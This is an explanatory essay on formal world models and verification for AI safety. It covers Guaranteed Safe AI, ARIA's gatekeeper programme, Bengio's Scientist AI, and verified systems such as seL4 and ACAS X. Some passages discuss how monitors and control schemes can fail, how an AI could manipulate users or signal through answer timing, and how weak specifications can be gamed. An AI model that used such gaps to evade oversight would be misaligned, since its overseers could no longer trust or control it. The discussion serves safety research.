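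Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that the successful systems still contained a lot of human design. For example, a convolutional network for recognising images applies the same filters everywhere in a picture because people decided that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Marcus had made a similar point about AlphaZero, whose programmers built in tree search as well as the rules. Even Deep Blue, the chess computer whose 1997 victory Sutton credits to massive search, judged positions by about 8,000 features that its developers had designed and tuned largely by hand.

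This reply shows that no one has built a system without human design. Sutton doesn't deny that, since people also design search and learning methods. The physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Welling raised the more serious objection that human knowledge is unnecessary where data are plentiful but needed where they are scarce. A computer can generate unlimited games of Go, but more computing power can't produce more records of a rare disease unless somebody writes a simulator of the disease.

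The history of the chess program Stockfish suggests that exact rules written by hand last longer than hand-written approximations. For years its developers improved a hand-written formula for judging positions, with terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety. In 2020 they added a small neural network for the same job, and by early 2024 they had removed the formula. The rules of chess are still written in ordinary code. NeuralGCM similarly kept the equations of motion but replaced hand-written approximations of clouds with learned ones.

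In his recent statements, Sutton accepts world models but objects to people writing them. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, suggest that an agent could plan with a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, and correct that model through experience. In a talk the same year on a proposed design called OaK, Sutton argued that the world is vastly larger than any agent, so designers can't build in what the agent will need to know, and the agent's model will always be approximate. He also told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that language models lack a true world model because they learn what people would say rather than what will happen. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, partly because language models depend so heavily on human knowledge.

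Marcus welcomed these remarks as agreement with his criticism of language models, but he and Sutton still disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants explicit, partly built-in models of objects, people and events, while Sutton wants the agent to learn all of this. Senator raises a concern separate from accuracy: the extensive knowledge in language models is uncurated and spread over so many numerical weights that people may be unable to examine it. Learning from experience would not by itself make a model easier to inspect. It also requires an agent to make mistakes and observe the results, which is harmless in chess but may be unacceptable for a power grid.

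## World models for AI safety guarantees

An AI system that runs a power grid can't be left to learn by trial and error, because its errors could cause blackouts. Some researchers therefore want to prove, before such a system takes control, that it will almost never cause serious harm. The proof would depend on a formal model of the grid and everything that affects it. A model with many small errors can still be useful for forecasting, but a proof can be worthless if the model wrongly rules out a single event.

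### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of a safety proof. The proof requires a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the outside world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the model. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible, or only that its probability stays below some limit.

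Suppose an AI controls the pump of the two water tanks, and the specification limits the chance of a spill in the next hour to 0.1%. The world model gives the water levels that could follow from each pump voltage. Without a world model, the specification could only restrict the AI's outputs, for instance by capping the voltage. The verifier has to show that the chance of a spill stays within the limit from every starting level and under every disturbance in the model. If a hole can clog and the model leaves this out, the real chance of a spill can exceed 0.1% even if the proof is correct.

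David Dalrymple, known as davidad, planned a working version for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the plan, in which a "gatekeeper" stands between a powerful AI and the world. AI systems search for a proof that a proposed controller is safe, and a small program checks the proof before anyone deploys the controller. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, so people don't have to trust or understand the AI that found it, though they do have to trust the checking program, the specification and the world model.

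One of Dalrymple's sample specifications is, in words,

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

To evaluate whether an AI causes harm, the world model must simulate the same circumstances twice, once with the AI acting and once with it idle. A model that only forecasts the usual course of events can't do that. Someone also has to define harm formally, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in general.

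### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if people managed to build it. Most of the examples in the table were added here to illustrate their definitions.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A chatbot that its developers only test |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | An AI weather model |
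| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote | Bengio's proposal |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full, whoever or whatever wrote them | NET-VISA, if seismologists checked every part |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A fluid model proved to cover whatever the molecules can do |
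| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a sorting program works on every input |

A sound abstraction leaves out detail without ruling out anything that the detailed laws allow. For example, a model of a tank might record only whether the water is above or below the halfway mark. The model is sound if it allows a move from "below" to "above" whenever any real level below the mark could rise past it in one step.

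Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the surroundings in these cases are known or controllable, and they place such handwritten models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. Level 4 requires a proof connecting the model to physics, and no such proof exists for a bucket model of a river or an equation for an epidemic. Most handwritten models of this sort would reach only level 3, even after a full audit.

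They also concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models entirely by hand when an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In those cases, they would have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, or have a learning system infer it from data. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with programs written by language models.

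One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it, but a proof about the final outcome is no stronger than the weakest model it depends on. For example, a proof that a grid stays stable would be unreliable if the model of electricity demand was wrong, even if the sensors were modelled perfectly.

### Sound without being exact

A safety proof can rest on imprecise predictions. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 co-authors, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a model predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, it is enough to prove that the machine never reaches 60, but not that it stays below 45, even if the real temperature never passes 30. A vague model can therefore leave some true safety claims unproven, but it won't prove false ones as long as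 it is sound.

Nondeterminism lets a modeller be vague about people in particular. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since it would amount to a general AI in its own right. Even with simple lotteries, the best possible predictor leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. They suggest listing a set B of possible behaviours instead and requiring

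P(harm | b) ≤ p for every behaviour b in B

Suppose p is set at 0.1% for a robot cart in a hospital corridor. The chance of a collision is 0.001% if a visitor keeps walking and 2% if the visitor suddenly turns back. If 99% of visitors keep walking, the average risk is about 0.02%, so the cart could pass under a model with these probabilities. A nondeterministic model has no probabilities for the two behaviours, so the cart must slow down because the 2% risk exceeds p. In return, the proof remains valid if more visitors start turning back, perhaps because they have learned that the cart always stops for them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the similar possibility that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

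The set must still include everything that people do. If a visitor might push the cart and B leaves this out, the model is unsound. But if B includes every physically possible act, such as covering the cart's sensors and jumping in front of it, the verifier can prove almost nothing useful. With nondeterminism, the modeller doesn't have to estimate how likely each behaviour is, but still has to decide which behaviours are possible. Nondeterminism also can't account for a cause that nobody thought of.

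### How quickly a guarantee weakens

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.37. The figure is a minimum, since many errors in a model do no harm, but few people would accept it for a power grid. Raising it to 0.99 would require an ε of about 0.00001. Engineers would need to test about 300,000 independent steps without an error to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that the error rate is that low.

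Even the guaranteed probability of 0.37 assumes that ε limits the risk at each step, whatever happened before it. If engineers know only that each step goes wrong in at most one run in 1,000, errors at different steps could fall in different runs, so that every run of 1,000 steps contains one. The guaranteed probability would then be zero.

The error rate must also hold under the conditions that the AI will bring about. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that these will differ from past conditions, because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Searching for a good controller adds to the problem, because among thousands of candidates, one that looks excellent only because of a mistake in the model can outrank all those the model assesses correctly. The error rate measured on ordinary behaviour may therefore be far lower than the error rate on the behaviour that the search selects.

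A model that is always sound can still become too vague. Let r be the greatest possible distance, in metres, between a drone's real position and its predicted one. At each step, existing differences grow by 10% and gusts of wind add up to 1 cm:

r → 1.1r + 0.01

Starting from zero, r is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. The prediction remains sound, but at 50 steps it can't show that the drone will stay inside a corridor 4 metres wide. The growth rate largely determines how long the bound stays useful:

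| Growth factor per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m | 1,378 m |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 2.1 m | 26 m |
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |

With any factor below 1, the bound eventually levels off, and with a factor of 0.9 it never exceeds 10 cm. A controller that keeps steering the drone back on course can produce such a factor, so proofs about well-controlled machines can cover long periods. Fresh measurements also limit the bound. If the drone measures its position to within 2 cm every ten steps, r never exceeds 0.21, even with the original factor of 1.1.

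Ammann recommends guarantees that last only a short time, which the verifier must renew before the system may continue. This works well for a machine that can stop safely at any moment. It is less useful for a decision such as reopening schools in an epidemic, because the effects of reopening continue after the guarantee runs out.

### Objections and replies

Ammann was answering two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software testing tool Hypothesis. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that large neural networks are far too big for anyone to prove things about their weights. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the proposal doesn't need such proofs because the gatekeeper checks what the AI produces. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree mainly about the world model.

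Dickson objects that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only needs to be sound. Her example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation where three extra springs represented the bat's soft rubber. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all of those against beginners. But as Ammann points out, the springs had no certified limit on their error, so the robot shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not whether anyone could have proved it sound.

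Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't follow. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and a model can be good enough to find it while being far too inaccurate for a proof of safety, which has to cover every way things could go wrong. For example, PoE-World could plan its way to the key in Montezuma's Revenge with a model that predicted the whole next scene correctly less than a third of the time.

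The debate over DNA synthesis machines shows how much the required world model depends on the safety specification. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a narrower test, checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but a model can be sound and still reject safe sequences. It still requires a model of how every relevant pair of proteins interacts. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes that a safety board list the permitted sequences and that the machine be proven to make nothing else. This is the most convincing of the three specifications, and it needs no biology in the world model because the board has already made the biological judgement.

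Dickson also objects that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. Ammann replies that only a model that must give exact predictions needs this, and that a nondeterministic model can start with a range. That is right in principle, but the range may grow. If the drone's starting position is uncertain by 5 cm, this adds 5.9 metres to the range after 50 steps with a growth factor of 1.1 per step, but less than a millimetre with a factor of 0.9. Ammann limits the proposal to fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, so the reply holds for those fields, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection for the open-ended AI threats that worry people most.

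Human psychology is even harder to model. A reader asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of it, so that a clever AI could not manipulate its users. Ammann's post contains part of an answer. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must prove that its solution is correct and unique, then the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it can choose at most one bit of information per use. Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, and limiting the number of uses to keep the total below that number.

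The counting is sound. Twenty uses allow about a million different messages, far fewer than a page of free text allows. But nobody knows how many bits are safe, and as the same reader noted, an AI could also send information by varying how long it takes to answer. Few of the things people want from AI have a single provable solution. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

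Averaging can work very well when people's choices are independent. If a million homes each independently use 1 kilowatt, give or take 1 kilowatt, total demand is 1,000 megawatts, give or take 1 megawatt. The choices are not independent if a storm warning makes everyone turn on the heating at once. Similar sudden changes in behaviour made many COVID-19 forecasts wrong, so a sound model of demand has to include them.

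Ammann's last safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions while the AI is working. If they don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system if it took over within the next two steps or so. A commenter, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if anyone really believed in the guarantee.

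This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", though engineers have good reason to monitor any system whose model might be wrong. But the monitor relies on the same model to judge whether a rescue is still possible, so an error in the model can make it act too late. Suppose a tank is 100 cm deep, the model allows the water to rise by at most 2 cm a second, and the backup needs two seconds to stop the pump. With one check per second, the monitor can let the AI fill the tank to 94 cm, because another second of filling and two of stopping would bring the water to exactly 100 cm. If the water can really rise by 3 cm a second, it reaches 97 cm at the next check. The monitor detects the error then, but the tank still overflows because the water can rise another 6 cm before the pump stops. Starting the backup 3 cm earlier would have prevented the spill, so a monitor works best with a margin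 for errors in the model as well as for the disturbances the model includes.

The same commenter dismisses the idea that useful sound models are feasible for such problems and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to complain less than a year after the proposal appeared. But nobody in the exchange could point to a sound and useful model of an open social setting, and those who propose to rely on such a model have the burden of producing one.

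### A predictor that does not act

Bengio would leave more of the world model to learning. In his proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, a neural network learns to estimate P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D, and to generate theories in proportion to that probability. The theories can be causal models, and training can favour those that remain intact when translated into ordinary language and back. Bengio calls this kind of system a Scientist AI. It is meant to be non-agentic, answering questions about what is likely without having goals or taking actions. If another AI proposed an action, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

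Suppose three theories fit the data:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.7%, so a 1% limit would allow the action. A more cautious rule could consider only theories with a probability of at least 5% and use the one that predicts the most harm. That is theory B, which gives a 2% chance of harm, so the rule would block the action. The cautious rule treats the choice between plausible theories as nondeterministic, and people have to set the 5% threshold.

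This approach requires people to write much less than a gatekeeper with an audited model does. They choose the language in which theories are written, the starting probabilities and the definition of harm, and the system learns the rest from data. But it gives weaker assurance. More computing brings the network's estimates closer to the correct probabilities, but if the system can't express any theory close to the truth, it can still end up confident and wrong, like the modeller with the two biased coins. Dalrymple and colleagues would test whether the system gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. This could reveal that it has overlooked a known theory, but wouldn't detect the absence of a theory nobody has thought of.

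Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a predictor without goals would stay that way. Somebody can ask it which action would be best, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. Whether the predictor acts as an agent therefore depends partly on how people use it, and a gatekeeper or some other control would still have to limit that use.

### ARIA turns to software

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of the proposal so far, and it has changed considerably. In the first thesis, Dalrymple wanted to show by experiment that a gatekeeper could manage a system such as an electricity grid, a supply chain, a clinical trial or a mobile phone network. AI systems would draft the world model with help from scientists and published papers, and people would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.

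Citing Sutton's bitter lesson, Dalrymple wanted people to build a general framework instead of a fixed list of the kinds of thing the world contains. Experts and AI could use the framework to write and combine many kinds of model, just as people use differential equations to model both planets and epidemics. ARIA funded more than 20 theory projects to develop such a framework, and its *Funded projects* still lists their goal as modelling a wide range of fields by sound overapproximation.

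The plan began to change in November 2025. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the specialised AI that the gatekeeper would need, but it cancelled the competition for this funding and decided to expand the tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the abilities planned for the specialised AI anyway.

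ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems too, because it no longer accepted a hypothesis behind the gatekeeper. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the gatekeeper was meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Projects already under way could finish, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how it works. Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

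A second thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with secure software. The division of work between people and AI has changed less than the applications have:

| Task | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
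| World model | AI and experts draft it, and people audit every change | People and AI develop it together, and people audit its assumptions |
| Specification | People deliberate on acceptable risks, with AI drafting the formal version | AI helps people to state their goals and find gaps, and people audit the result |
| Proof | AI finds it and a small program checks it | The same, with many AI agents working in parallel |
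| First application | Physical systems such as power grids | Software security |

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples and direct reviewers to the decisions that matter. It is still unclear whether a small team can audit the work of many agents, given that PoE-World's model of a single Atari game ran to over 4,000 lines.

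In the second thesis, Ammann also suggests that for some of the hardest subjects (climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy), verification may have to aim for consistency, a more modest goal than correctness. A proof of consistency could show that an epidemic model doesn't contradict its own stated assumptions, but not that the epidemic will follow the model. Dalrymple and colleagues had doubted that people could write accurate enough models of much the same subjects by hand.

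Software is a much easier place to start because much of the relevant world is itself a program. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covers only attacks that consist of sending bits to a machine. In principle, people can specify everything the machine should do in response and prove that it does nothing else. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with suppliers or read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

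AI was already fairly good at the remaining work in 2025. In a test with 12,504 formal specifications, general-purpose language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean. Today's models are much stronger. But the specifications in that test were already written, and ARIA leaves it to people to decide whether a specification is the right one.

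The May call offered £20 million, and ARIA has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component under a stated list of assumptions, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. ARIA requires this test because it accepts that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real one, and an assumption about the underlying hardware or software may fail in use.

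## Verified systems and the assumptions that failed

ARIA's plan to attack its own verified software has good precedent, because most of the bugs that researchers have found in earlier verified systems came from false assumptions about what surrounded the verified code. A proof about a program has the form

if A is true, the program satisfies S

where S is the specification and A is a list of assumptions about the processor, the network, the pilot or whatever else the program depends on. Take a proof that the two water tanks will not spill. If the proof-checking software has a bug, the statement may be false. If S mentions only spills, the program can satisfy S and still let a tank run dry. If A assumes that the holes stay clear and one clogs, a tank can spill even though the proof is valid and the specification is what everyone wanted. Since A is a small hand-written world model, its failures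 are evidence of how well people write such models.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which must agree even when some crash or the network loses messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They spent over eight months reading the code and testing the systems with duplicated messages, failed disk operations and other faults, and found 16 bugs.

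| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a kind that can lose or repeat messages |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a crash in the prover, IronFleet's tools reported success |

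Most of the false assumptions were mundane. In Chapar, a repeated network message could make an old update overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply without the message it answered. Verdi relied on the assumption that a packet could be any size. When one server fell about 2,500 requests behind, the leading server tried to send it all of them in one packet, failed, and stopped answering its own clients. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

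Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. A bank using such a program could process a withdrawal twice if the customer's computer sent the request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't require the program to discard repeated requests. People can therefore disagree about whether a specification is wrong even when they agree on what it requires.

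The bug in IronFleet's build tool was potentially the most serious, since it could make the tool accept any program, even one that asserted something false. But the serious tool bugs were in supporting code, such as the part that read the prover's output, not in the part that checked proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right. In a single year, users of four unverified systems reported 12 bugs in the corresponding components. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable. There is still good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code, because a mistake there survives only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake. In the shim layer, one mistake is enough to cause a failure. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim bugs.

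The faulty parts were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing can evidently find many false assumptions once people know which parts to test.

### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and most of it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

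Six of the bugs in CompCert silently produced wrong code, and all six were in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. One involved the comparison

−1 ≤ (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert evaluated it as false, apparently because it treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, so it can't hold anything below −32,768. The model didn't include this limit, and CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

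Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time testing it. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs in its early stage by extending the proof to more of that stage.

### The seL4 kernel and a helicopter

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has about 10,000 lines of C and keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. These include that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on these assumptions instead.

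The proof that secrets don't leak from seL4 assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4's developers already know this is false, because the model leaves out timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that use timing to read secrets from ordinary processors. The attacks didn't contradict the proof, but seL4's developers still had to add a defence against Meltdown for affected Intel processors. They also caution that users may expect behaviour that none of the proofs cover.

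The best-known test of seL4 under attack was HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2013 its "red team" of professional hackers broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4 and confined the camera software to its own partition. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had six weeks to attack the new version and failed. DARPA then gave the hackers access to the camera partition, and they couldn't get out of it.

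The attackers tried again in February 2017, during a flight with people on board. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera partition. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team reported that a small drone from the same programme also withstood attacks at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021. These accounts come from the sponsor and the developers, but the helicopter trial was unusually demanding because the attackers were given the code and control of one partition.

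The trial tested a narrow set of claims. Kathleen Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* lists memory safety and protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages among the properties the researchers proved. They excluded radio jamming and assumed nobody could guess the encryption keys. A hacker who controls the camera can still send false data to the mission software, which has to check it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone. The HACMS approach works when isolating components is enough to guarantee the desired property. Isolation isn't enough to avoid another aircraft, for instance, because that also depends on how the other aircraft moves.

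### Aircraft that fly in straight lines

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions by telling pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The system chooses its advice from a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised using a probabilistic model of flight. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues wrote a separate model, proved which advice was safe in it, and compared the result with the table.

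They counted it as a near collision if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In their model the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot who gets the advice doesn't turn either, but can change vertical speed. If the aircraft has an upward speed v and the advice is to climb, then t seconds after the pilot responds it has gained at least

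vt + ½(g/4)t²

until it reaches the advised rate of climb, where g is gravitational acceleration. The pilot may climb faster than this, so the model allows every path above the curve. An intruder that stays far enough below all of these paths is safe, whichever one the pilot takes. The model is therefore nondeterministic about how strongly the pilot responds but exact about the intruder.

The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 situations in the table. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, about 15 billion (2.3%) were counterexamples, where ACAS X gave advice that the proof didn't cover even though other advice would have been provably safe.

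In a counterexample with no delay, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. The intruder starts 1,200 feet higher and is descending at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without any advice, they would cross in height well before meeting horizontally and pass about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot to stop climbing. The pilot's aircraft gains another 155 feet as it levels off, and the intruder descends to 89 feet above that aircraft's starting height, so they pass only 66 feet apart. The cause was mainly a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and ACAS X's designers then began to improve that estimate.

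Many of the other counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X would have corrected its advice later, whereas the model assumed that the pilot followed the original advice forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for a later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would react. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between the table's entries and its sensors are imperfect.

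The model's most questionable assumption is that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, call such restrictions severe. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can change its height or direction, even in ways that make a collision more likely, and prove that the other pilot has a safe response in certain situations. They still have to limit the intruder's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

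Pilots may also disobey the system's advice. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany, and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. A proof that assumes pilots follow the system's advice would not have covered this accident.

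### Reactor accidents, calculated and counted

For nuclear reactors, engineers calculate how often the core should suffer serious damage. They list events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail during a power cut with a frequency of

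0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year

or once in 50,000 years. Models of existing plants usually give totals between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year of operation.

The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, cores have melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if Fukushima counts once. If every reactor had the same calculated frequency and accidents were independent, the chance of at least three accidents would be as follows:

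| Calculated frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore compatible with the most pessimistic of these figures but hard to reconcile with the most optimistic. The physicist Suvrat Raju concluded in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record rules out the industry's calculations with very high confidence. George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has defended the models against such comparisons. A worldwide average mixes very different designs, and operators have made changes after each accident, so the average may not describe any reactor running today. Counting only American plants leaves a single accident, too few to settle the matter.

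Another defence is that many of the published figures covered only equipment failures and human errors inside the plant. If so, the Fukushima accident doesn't refute those figures, but nobody should have treated them as the total risk. The tsunami there was about 14 metres high, and the plant's design allowed for about 6. The water disabled most of the backup generators and the electrical switchgear together, so their failures were not independent. In the example above, a flood that cuts outside power and disables both generators once in 1,000 years would make the true frequency about 50 times the calculated one. Better data on how often each generator fails to start would not reveal that the calculation had left out the flood.

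### What people choose to verify

Most verified systems have surroundings that are simple or that their owners control. A compiler reads one file and writes another, and a kernel responds to a fixed list of requests. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) asks whether some kinds of system are unsuited to formal verification. If engineers mostly verify the systems that are easiest to model, their success with those systems is weak evidence of how well verification would work for a hospital or an economy.

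Engineers can also make some assumptions true. Someone who runs seL4 can remove a device that might overwrite the kernel, or verify the device's driver. An airline can train pilots to follow ACAS X's advisories, though training is less reliable than removing a device. Nobody can make the public behave as an epidemic model assumes, and because of the qualification problem, no list of assumptions about the public would ever be complete.

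The published bug counts also don't show how often the systems fail. Fonseca and colleagues studied three prototypes and focused mainly on their code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating system or hardware. The helicopter faced one team of attackers for a limited time. But this evidence probably understates the difficulty of more open environments, because false assumptions caused so many of the bugs even in software that experts had chosen to verify.

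### When AI writes the proof

The work of writing proofs used to be a major reason for verifying so little. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 500 lines of code. AI is now greatly reducing that work. In 2025 the benchmark VERINA tested language models on writing programs, specifications and proofs for 189 tasks in the proof language Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote a correct specification 51% of the time but a valid proof only 3.6% of the time. Language models have since become far better at proofs.

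A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but no program can be sure what a person wanted. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues that turning informal requests into precise specifications is a central challenge for AI-written code. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the AI writes this specification:

each item in the output is at least as large as the one before it

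If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Lahiri suggests checking specifications against tests and asking the user questions about examples. For the input 3, 1, 2, a user can easily confirm that 1, 2, 3 is right and an empty list is wrong.

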